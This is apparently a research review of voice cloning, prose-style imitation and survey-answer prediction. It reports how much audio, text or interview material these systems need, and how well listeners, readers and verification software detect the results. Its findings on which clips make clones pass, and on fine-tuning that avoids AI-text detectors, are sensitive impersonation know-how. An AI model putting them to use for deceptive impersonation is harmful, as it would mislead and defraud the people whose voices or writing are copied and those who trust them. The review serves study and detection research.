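A short clip shows how someone was speaking at that moment, which may not be how they usually speak. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with recordings of the same people reading a passage normally, fast, slowly and in a high voice. They gave the system one of these recordings as the clip and had it speak new sentences. Compared with speech cloned from the normal reading, speech cloned from the fast reading was 7.0% shorter, from the slow reading 13.4% longer, and from the high-pitched reading about six semitones higher.

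A person's prosody, meaning their typical pauses, emphasis and intonation, only becomes apparent over many sentences. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, built a system to learn it from long recordings and tested it on 37 Chinese and English speakers. They compared each cloned sentence with the person's real recording of the same sentence. Speaker similarity stayed roughly flat as the supplied audio grew from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, but speaking rate, emphasis and intonation became more like the real recording's up to about ten minutes of audio, then stopped improving.

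The improvement was modest. For Chinese speakers, the correlation between the rise and fall of pitch in the clone and in the real recording was 0.437 for an ordinary system with a ten-second clip and 0.474 for the new system with ten minutes. The error in pitch range fell from 5.0 to 4.5 semitones. Still, the new system with ten minutes of recordings did slightly better than separate models fine-tuned on each speaker's whole collection, which averaged about 1.7 hours. It beat them on six of eight measures of prosody in each language.

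The line for timbre is flat partly because the system takes timbre from a separate speaker encoder. It uses the long recording only for prosody, so extra minutes could have little effect on timbre.

An earlier version of the system, given the same ten minutes of audio, also scored 0.437 on pitch correlation, no better than the ordinary system with ten seconds. The long recordings helped only after an extra stage of training, in which the system learned to match a model fine-tuned on about 20 hours of speech from one expressive speaker, who was not in the test.

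Prosody probably needs more audio than timbre because it depends on what the person is saying. Chen and colleagues compared sentences by the same speaker and found that those with similar wording had more similar prosody than randomly chosen ones in 62.6% of comparisons. Their system searches a recording of the speaker for passages similar to the sentence it has to speak, and a ten-minute recording is more likely to contain one than a ten-second recording.

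### Which seconds to use

Choosing a good clip can help almost as much as having a longer one. Turetzky and Adi took a random 30-second stretch of each YouTube recording and cut it into 19 clips of 3, 5 or 10 seconds, some of which overlapped. They generated speech from every clip, picked the best clip based on some sentences, and tested it on others. Using the best three-second clip instead of a random one raised speaker similarity by 0.077 to 0.099, depending on the model. Using a random ten-second clip instead of a random three-second one raised it by 0.094 to 0.125. The choice of clip mattered much less at ten seconds, because longer clips from the same person are more alike.

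It's hard to tell which clip is best without trying them all. The usual practice is to pick the clip that quality-prediction software rates highest. The same software then rated the resulting clones as more natural, but speaker similarity didn't change. One reason may be that the software favoured short clips. It gave its top rating to a three-second clip for 80% of the recordings, although only about half of the candidates were that short.

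Saygili and colleagues had slightly more success with a similar rule. Using the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a similarity of 0.672, compared with 0.637 for the first 20 seconds, but they advise caution with differences under 0.05. Serious noise had a much clearer effect. When background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, their model skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source cloning models under realistic conditions, including noisy clips, long texts and several languages, and found weaknesses in all of these.

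The score also drops when the clip and the new text are in different languages. In tests by Mikheev and colleagues, it fell by about 0.05. The Turkish system did far worse, with a similarity of 0.41 for clones made from English recordings. Published figures for a few seconds of audio mostly assume a clean recording in the same language as the new text, unlike a voice message from a busy street.

### Authorship attribution and verification

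Software can test written imitations in two ways. Attribution software picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. Verification software checks whether the same person wrote two texts, or whether a disputed text belongs with a known author's writing. Attribution is easier for an imitation to pass, because the text only has to be closer to the target's writing than to any other candidate's.

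Some verification methods are simple enough to follow by hand. One counts how many nine-character sequences a disputed text shares with the author's known writing. Another checks whether the text is closer to that writing than to similar texts by other people. A third builds a statistical model of the author's grammar from words such as "of", "but" and "which". Newer methods compare embeddings, as speaker verification does.

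Forensic experts usually express the result as a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different authors})}$$

A positive value supports the claim that the author wrote the text, a negative value supports the claim that someone else did, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

These methods work well on ordinary human writing. Gupta and Ishihara tested six embedding models on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. Given one pair of reviews by the same author and another pair by different authors, the best model rated the same-author pair as more alike 96% of the time.

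### What a handful of writing samples achieves

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of imitation by prompting. The test used texts by 400 people: 150 writers of work emails, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. Six language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) each received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, then tried to write that text in the person's style. As a control, some of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

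The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models, show the pattern. Attribution counts as successful here if the real author is among the software's top five guesses.

| Type of text | Verified, no samples | Verified, five samples | Attributed, no samples | Attributed, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Email | 86.0% | 96.4% | 28.9% | 59.6% |
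| Reddit | 53.3% | 65.9% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 19.6% | 44.3% |

The high scores for news are almost no evidence of imitation. The model passed verification 93.9% of the time without any samples of the journalist's writing, so it can't have been copying their style. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the summary revealed the subject. Only the difference between the columns measures what the samples contributed. For email, the samples doubled the rate of attribution. For blogs they also doubled the rate of verification, but roughly four out of five imitations still failed.

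Wang and colleagues compared 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 samples with three of the models, and the scores hardly changed, so almost all the gain from having samples comes from the first two. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For email, it cut attribution from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues think this is because samples on one topic show less of the author's range.

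The imitations also tended to read like machine output. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human but only about 20% of Gemini's other texts. It classified almost all the real texts as human.

### The same emails with different results

Zeng and Nini, in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, also used Enron emails but got a much less favorable result. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite one person's text in the style of another, with targets drawn from 76 writers of emails, 46 of text messages and 60 of tweets. They then tested the imitations with six established verification methods. The log-likelihood ratios were mostly negative for all three types of text, which is evidence against the target having written them. Tweets were the easiest to reject, and emails gave the least certain results.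 One of the six methods, a neural network called AdHominem, was often inconclusive.

The two studies differ in how much the topic could help an imitation pass. Wang and colleagues took the summary from a real email by the target, and the verification software could use both topic and style. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite somebody else's text, so the topic was not a clue to the target. For half of their methods, they also replaced topic words with grammatical labels. The 96% pass rate for emails therefore probably reflects topic at least as much as style.

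Zeng and Nini found that more elaborate prompts were not reliably better than a one-sentence request. They tried instructions that the model wrote for itself, a role-playing prompt with advice about punctuation and rare words, and a long procedure in which the model drafted several plans and passages and voted on them.

Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person. LUAR, a neural method, correctly rejected imitation emails 69% more often than genuine emails by other people. This is probably because people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. In all three types of text, its writing had a more varied vocabulary and fewer recurring phrases than the target authors' own. Zeng and Nini suggest that the neural methods may partly be detecting machine writing in general. If so, a rejection doesn't always mean that GPT-4o failed to imitate the particular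 author's style.

### Copying and imitating

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might do better. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by the target, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They used a simple prompt and a more detailed one with style advice and a strong instruction not to copy. An imitation passed if LUAR placed it within the distance that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.

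The table shows the pass rate under each prompt and how many sentences each model copied exactly from the reviews it received. For comparison, Gupta and Ishihara split each author's six reviews in half and found 58 sentences that appeared in both halves.

| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, simple | Copied sentences, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
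| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Apart from the last two columns, the results clearly favor Gemini 3 Pro, but it took whole sentences from the author's reviews and adapted others. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's version replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". Telling it not to copy made little difference.

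A model can score well on an embedding-based measure of style by copying an author's sentences, because they are already in the author's style. But copying doesn't show that the model has learned the style. A copied sentence also has to fit the new subject, which is easy for "I would buy this again" and much harder for anything specific. Anyone who has the original reviews can find the overlap with a text search.

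The other five models' reviews mostly shared fewer phrases with the author's writing than the author's own reviews shared with one another. On average, they were also further from the author's style than a randomly chosen review by a different person. Claude Opus came closest without copying heavily, but passed only 2.5% of the time overall.

These authors were probably relatively easy to imitate, because Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 with the most consistent style out of 2,144. Even within this group, the models generally got closer to the more consistent writers. A typical reviewer, whose style varies more from one review to the next, would probably be harder to imitate. Authors with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder than the others.

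All of these tests used ordinary prompts and models that now have successors. Gupta and Ishihara cite work in which more deliberate methods fooled some verification software. The results therefore show what someone with a chatbot and a few samples could expect at the start of 2026, not the most a language model can do.

### Why timbre needs seconds and more prose samples add little

Timbre and prose style both stop improving early as a model gets more data from the person. By then, a clone's timbre is already close to the speaker's, but most imitations of prose still fail.

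Part of the difference is how often the evidence appears. A speaker's timbre affects almost every sound they make, so a three-second clip gives a system dozens of frames to learn from. Written habits appear less often. If an author uses a certain turn of phrase once every 500 words, it will appear about four times in the 2,100 words that Gupta and Ishihara supplied, and many of the author's other habits won't appear at all.

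But too little text can't be the whole explanation. LUAR can usually detect whether two 700-word reviews have the same author, so a single review contains a good deal of information about style. Wang and colleagues also found that ten samples don't work noticeably better than two, though they should if too little text were the main problem.

More likely, language models don't make good use of the samples. A voice-cloning system trains specifically to predict one recording of a person from another, while a general-purpose chatbot trains mainly to write helpful text. The chatbot develops strong writing habits of its own, and adding samples to the prompt doesn't weaken them. Gupta and Ishihara trained software to identify whether a human or one of the six models had written a review, and which model it was. The software was right about 87% of the time, even though every model had been trying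 to write like someone else.

Fine-tuning could weaken them because it changes the model itself, although the best evidence for this comes from human readers. The experiment with long recordings is consistent with this. Ten minutes of audio barely improved the intonation of Chen and colleagues' system until they trained the system to use that much audio.

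## Voice and prose imitation judged by people

Most listeners accept a voice clone made from a few seconds of audio as the person it imitates. Trained writers usually reject a language model's imitation of an author when it is based on 20 samples of the author's prose, but they prefer imitations by a model fine-tuned on all the author's books to those by their fellow writers. Almost none of the studies behind these findings varied the amount of material, so they show how much was enough to pass a particular test, but not the minimum needed.

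### Clones from a few seconds of audio

Barrington and colleagues started with recordings of 220 Americans who had each responded to 32 prompts. They cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only the person's first two recordings. The clones then spoke the words of the other recordings, so each clip had a real and a cloned version. The test clips averaged about five seconds.

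In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. To make the task harder, the researchers matched each speaker with the other person whose voice embedding was most similar.

| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
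| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83.3% |
| Two clips of one clone | 100% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A real clip and a clone of someone else | 3.6% |

The last two rows rule out that listeners simply answered "same" every time. While 59% of listeners accepted every pair of real clips from one speaker, only 27% accepted every pairing of a speaker with their clone. Listeners nearly always judged two clips of one clone to be the same person, so the clone's voice was consistent. When they rejected a clone, they had probably noticed a steady difference between it and the speaker.

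Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, and about a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones. Compared with real recordings, the clones were therefore more convincing as the right person (83% against 100%) than as a human (39% against 67%).

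### Clones from minutes of audio

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) at Queen Mary University of London and University College London cloned voices with the same company's service, using about four minutes of audio per speaker (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*). Fifty listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each speaking one sentence. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human.

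A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, $F$ is the share of clones that the listener calls human, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the listener can't tell them apart at all. The average was 0.10, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment, with another 50 listeners and some extra AI voices that imitated nobody in particular, listeners called 72% of real voices and 70% of clones human. The average $d'$ was 0.13, which is reliably above zero but tiny.

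In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) cloned Spanish and Japanese voices from one to two minutes of audio each, which is between the amounts used in these studies. Their 54 listeners classified 59% of clips correctly.

| Study | Audio per clone | Real voices called human | Clones called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | A few seconds | 67% | 39% |
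| San Segundo and colleagues | 1 to 2 minutes | about 66% | about 48% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | About 4 minutes | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | About 4 minutes | 72% | 70% |

The gap between real and cloned voices shrinks as the audio gets longer, but the studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations, which listeners use as cues, from both the real and the cloned recordings. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the six recordings that everyone classified correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "um"s. San Segundo and colleagues generated at least three versions of each clone and kept the best, and half of their clips were in a language that most of the listeners did not speak.

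A fair test would give one system different amounts of audio from the same people. The closest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose listener ratings rose only slightly between two and eight seconds of audio. Lavan and colleagues' four-minute result does not measure how closely each voice resembled the person it imitated, because they asked only whether it sounded human.

### Whether knowing the speaker helps

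The evidence is contradictory on whether people detect a cloned voice more easily when they know the speaker. San Segundo and colleagues used clips of celebrities for part of their test and asked listeners whether they knew each voice. Knowing it made no significant difference. They cite a 2015 experiment in which listeners scored about 50% whether or not the speaker was famous, and a 2021 repeat, with a newer cloning system, in which accuracy rose to about 80% for famous speakers. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which listeners heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

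Knowing a speaker may even make listeners worse at detecting a fake. In CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, Hope McVean describes preliminary results from 120 listeners, who recognised as fake 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a presenter with a smaller following. One listener decided that a clip was really Trump because the speaker was an "idiot". People who know a speaker well can judge a clip by whether the message seems in character, but a forger has complete control over the message. Two speakers are far too few, though, to separate the effect of fame from other differences between their voices.

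Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of these people then rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on every trait except dominance. They gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the real person.

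Friends therefore seem to notice flaws that strangers can't, since a stranger has nothing to compare the clone with. But these listeners did not have to decide whether a clip was real, and they could find a voice less trustworthy without recognising it as fake.

Kuch, Heisler and colleagues had people talk with a humanlike robot that sometimes spoke in a clone of the participant's own voice, and most did not recognise it straight away. They had no reason to expect it, and a good copy can still sound unfamiliar because people are used to hearing themselves partly through the bones of the skull.

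### Unusual voices come out more ordinary

Rosi and colleagues suggest that strangers prefer clones because cloning systems smooth out accents and speaking styles, bringing them closer to what most people like. Other studies have found signs of the same smoothing. One listener in the study by San Segundo and colleagues spotted a clone because it spoke Castilian Spanish, while the celebrity speaks Andalusian. Listeners mentioned regional accent in six explanations, and all six answers were correct. Yang and colleagues' listeners also found clones less like the originals when the speakers had heavy accents.

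The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) covers research in which voice clones were more intelligible in noise than the people they copied. The effect was clearest for disordered voices. In another summary published by the society, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues describe cloning 12 people from about one minute of speech each. Six had healthy voices and six had dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. In three experiments with more than 60 listeners, people had more trouble telling a clone from the real speaker when the voice was healthy, and they identified AI speech more easily when it imitated a dysphonic voice. The system had cleaned up the disorder that made the dysphonic voices distinctive, and in background noise those clones were easier to understand than the real speakers.

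A system that relies on its prior when it has little audio would make this kind of error, and more audio from the speaker should correct it. But more audio won't help if the system learned from too few disordered voices to represent one. Bottalico and colleagues tested only one amount of audio, so either explanation could be right. For now, figures such as "a few seconds" apply best to people with common accents and healthy voices.

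### Suspicion, practice and longer listening

Whether a clone passes as real can depend on what the listener expects. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips as real or fake, and compared the results with those from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fake clips fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, although the fakes now came from 138 systems, many of them much newer. Accuracy on real clips fell further, from 72.7% to 64.1%.

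Players became worse at telling real clips from fakes between 2021 and 2026, most likely because the fakes improved. Converting the percentages to $d'$ gives about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech without getting worse at hearing the flaws in fakes, which is only partly convincing. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips fake across the board and caught more of the fakes, but they didn't.

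The game itself might also have caused the suspicion. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real voices to two groups. Listeners called them human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the others were clones. Good fakes make people doubt the real recordings played alongside them, even within a single session. The 2026 game would have had this effect even on players who had never worried about deepfakes.

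Warnings and training don't reliably help people detect synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. Changing the instructions, the participants' mood or the labels giving a recording's source had no overall effect on accuracy. Participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to cloned voices without improving their answers. People may therefore hear differences that they don't know how to interpret.

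Immediate feedback seemed to help in Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after every clip. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds, and those who continued past 15 rounds scored 71.0%, though some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task as a mild distraction while they listened to newsreaders and clones of their voices, and accuracy did not generally fall.

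Barrington and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether a voice was real or artificial when clips were longer, and when the speech was spontaneous rather than read aloud. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for read speech, 77% for spontaneous speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. The spontaneous clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. In the identity test, however, longer clips led to more "same person" answers, with real and cloned speakers counted together. Extra listening time may help people detect a cloned voice without making it less recognisable as the person.

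### Imitations of fifty authors

The most informative experiment on prose compares language models with skilled human imitators. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 excerpts by the author they were imitating, a description of that author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt.

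For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original excerpts. They left the passages that the human writers had to recreate out of the training data.

Readers compared a human imitation with a machine imitation without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations. To judge style, they also saw the author's own passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style and voice. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates.

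The results are easy to misread because the study gives them as odds ratios. The ratio here divides the odds that a reader chooses the machine's passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human's. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, then

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers preferred the machine's passage about three times in four, not eight times in nine. The percentages for prompting below come from this formula, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report the ones for fine-tuning.

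| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompting | Machine chosen, prompting | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | Machine chosen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both questions. General readers had no preference on style between human writers and prompted models, but they also barely agreed with one another, perhaps because many of them did not know what to look for. Their agreement on style was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

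Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For GPTZero, the figures were 91% and 0%. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but someone would still have to piece the model's short passages together into a manuscript.

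### Why the minimum for prose is still unknown

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on 0.89 million to 10.9 million tokens per author and found no link between the amount of text and how often readers preferred the model's writing. The low end of that range may be plenty, but the only smaller amount they tested was the 20 excerpts in the prompt, a condition that differs in method as well as amount. A model fine-tuned on one novel, or on a few essays, might do almost as well or might fail completely.

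The lack of a link is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each author was tested with only one amount of text, so the comparison is between different authors, some of whom are presumably easier to imitate. Each fine-tuned model also supplied just one passage, which readers compared with three human imitations, so an author's score depends heavily on how well that passage happened to turn out. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the model struggled with Tony Tulathimutte's style, partly because he has written fewer books and so provided less text. Dhillon also mentions Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and internet slang, and one author isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered.

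The token counts probably overstate how much each author wrote. At three words to four tokens, 10.9 million tokens is about 8.2 million words, or more than a hundred books of 50,000 to 80,000 words each. No author in the study is likely to have written that much. The counts may include several passes through the same text during training, in which case there was considerably less distinct text from each author.

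These authors are famous, however, and GPT-4o had very likely seen their books, or extracts or reviews of them, before the researchers fine-tuned it. The model would have to learn an unknown person's style entirely from the text that person supplied, so the same number of tokens might produce a worse imitation.

Finally, the model's imitations were compared only with those of human writers. Readers who saw the author's own passage used it as a reference and never had to pick it out from the imitations. A fine-tuned model's passages could win three-quarters of these comparisons and still be easy to tell from the author's. The comparison was also uneven, because the human writers' instructions included 20 excerpts, while the model had trained on everything the author had published.

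### The Dennett experiment

An older experiment did compare a model with the person it imitated. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and kept the model's first four answers to each without choosing the best. The 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from each set of five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

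*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. That is far better than chance but well below what Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to pick the answer by an "actual human philosopher", scored close to chance.

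GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest. The design still measures emulation better than a contest between imitators would, because the real person was one of the options. The results suggest that knowing the subject matter helps judges at least as much as knowing the man, since the blog readers matched the specialists. Knowing the person may matter more for private messages, where Guo and colleagues found that a volunteer's friends were better than strangers at picking out his real replies.

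### Where people and software disagree

A few seconds of audio are usually enough to clone an ordinary voice convincingly, whether people or software judge the result. The clones that Saygili and colleagues made from five seconds of audio would usually pass speaker-verification software, and listeners accepted about four-fifths of Barrington and colleagues' clones. But listeners notice accents, which most speaker embeddings don't capture.

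People and software differ much more at deciding whether a voice is real. In Müller and Choong's game, players were right 68.7% of the time and a software detector 94.5%. The detector's score fell to 83.7% on speech from systems that work like language models, which include many of the newest. Detectors are known to do badly on systems they were not trained on. Human accuracy also varies with the material. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put average human accuracy on audio at 62%, but that figure comes from only eight results.

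Expert readers judge prose imitations more like the software does than like other readers do. Among the prompted imitations in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, a passage that the detector Pangram rated as certainly machine-written had about one-sixth the odds of winning an expert's vote on style compared with one rated as certainly human. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the detector had picked up. The experts' votes also fit the authorship-verification results, in which most prompted imitations fail.

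After fine-tuning, both groups of readers preferred the model's passages, and the detectors rarely flagged them as machine-written. But a detector only tests whether a passage looks human, not whether it resembles a particular author's work. The imitations by the 28 writers passed every time, though no one mistook them for Han Kang's work.

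## Predicting a person's answers from a two-hour interview

A model can sound or write like someone without being able to predict their answers to new questions. Park and colleagues tested prediction on survey answers the model had not seen. A two-hour interview raised the model's accuracy to 69.4%, from 60.4% with demographics alone. A random fifth of the interview produced about three-quarters of that gain.

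### The interview and the test

A recruitment firm found the 1,052 participants through an online panel in mid-2024, using quotas so that the sample roughly resembled US adults. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer read questions in a synthetic voice and transcribed the replies, and GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. The script had 99 questions, and the interviewer asked about 82 follow-ups per person. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average.

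The script was a shortened version of one from the American Voices Project, a study based on long interviews about American life. Park and colleagues used an existing script so that they couldn't tailor the questions, even by accident, to the answers they wanted to predict.

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

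Some GSS questions closely matched questions in the interview, so the model could have copied the answers from the transcript. The researchers used a language model to compare all 54,694 possible pairs, checked the matches by hand, and dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions. One of the 27 asked for the participant's star sign, which follows from the date of birth given in the interview. Keeping the 27 questions would have raised the interview-based model's score from 69.4% to 72.4%.

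For each prediction, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, received a participant's material, up to four questions, and instructions to answer as that person would.

### How much the interview added

| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographics (age, gender, race, party, ideology) | 60.4% |
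| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics fall 19.1 points short of the participants' own consistency. The interview and survey together close

$$\frac{72.8-60.4}{79.5-60.4}=\frac{12.4}{19.1}\approx 65\%$$

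of that gap. Either one alone closes a little under half, and the fine-tuned model closes 77%.

The 65% is slightly too high because the material and the answers being predicted both came from the first round of the study, whereas the participants' own 79.5% measures agreement across two weeks. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the second round of answers, agreement fell to 70.7% for the combined data and stayed at 60.3% for demographics. On that fairer comparison, the combined data close about 54% of the gap.

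The interview also helped much more with some questions than with others.

| Type of question | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67 questions) | 62% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class (18) | 45% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
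| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

Facts and self-descriptions make up about a third of the questions but account for roughly two-thirds of the interview's gain. On political attitudes, predictions from the two-hour interview were only 5 points better than predictions from five demographic facts. Adding the survey answers improved them by another 4 points, presumably because one opinion is good evidence about another.

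That advantage depends on having answers to closely related questions. In an earlier test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, survey answers predicted 64.3% of GSS responses when the researchers withheld only the question being predicted. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when they withheld the whole block of questions around it. Interviews predicted 64.0% for the same people, so they may be the safer source when nobody knows in advance what the model will have to predict.

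### What the model already knew

Comparing the language model with a conventional classifier, trained separately for each question, is one way to measure how much the model's general knowledge helps. The classifier predicted each answer from the participant's demographics and other survey answers, but it had to learn from other participants how these related to the question. It was right 57.6% of the time when trained on 25 other people, 66.9% with 100, 69.8% with 200 and 72.6% with 841.

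Given only the survey answers, Claude Opus scored 69.3% without seeing anyone else's answer to the target question. Its prior knowledge was therefore as useful as nearly 200 people's answers to each question. The GSS is probably a favourable case, since it has run for decades and language models' training data presumably includes a great deal about its results. A model would have less relevant training data for a company's private questionnaire about a new product.

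### Where the 85% figure came from

The study is still best known for reporting in its first version, in 2024, that its simulations matched participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the system as able to simulate the attitudes of more than 1,000 real people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how people would evaluate Canada's AI strategy, cited the 85% figure as recently as November 2026.

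That figure is a normalised accuracy, and choosing the most common answer already scores about 75% on the same scale. Park and colleagues later removed the overlapping questions, corrected several errors in their analysis and reran everything with a newer model. They now report raw accuracy first. On the original normalised scale, the revised interview-based predictions score 83% with GPT-4o and 88% with Claude Opus.

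Using the interview instead of demographics raised accuracy by about nine points with both models. With the newer model, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4% using the interview and from 56.2% to 60.4% using demographics. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better general knowledge of how Americans answer surveys. GPT-4o's demographic predictions were an easy baseline to beat because they were less accurate than choosing the most common answer.

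Smaller models have improved too. On the same 50 interviews, GPT-4o mini scored 59%, GPT-5 mini 66% and GPT-6 Luna 68%, compared with 70% for the full-size GPT-6.1 Sol.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but the revisions came afterwards.

### Most of the gain from a fifth of the transcript

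To find out how much of the interview the model needed, Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each participant's question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth therefore kept

$$\frac{67.1-60.4}{69.4-60.4}=\frac{6.7}{9.0}\approx 74\%$$

of the interview's gain over demographics. It amounts to about 24 minutes of conversation and 1,300 of the participant's words. Those 1,300 words were worth 6.7 points, and the other 5,200 added 2.3.

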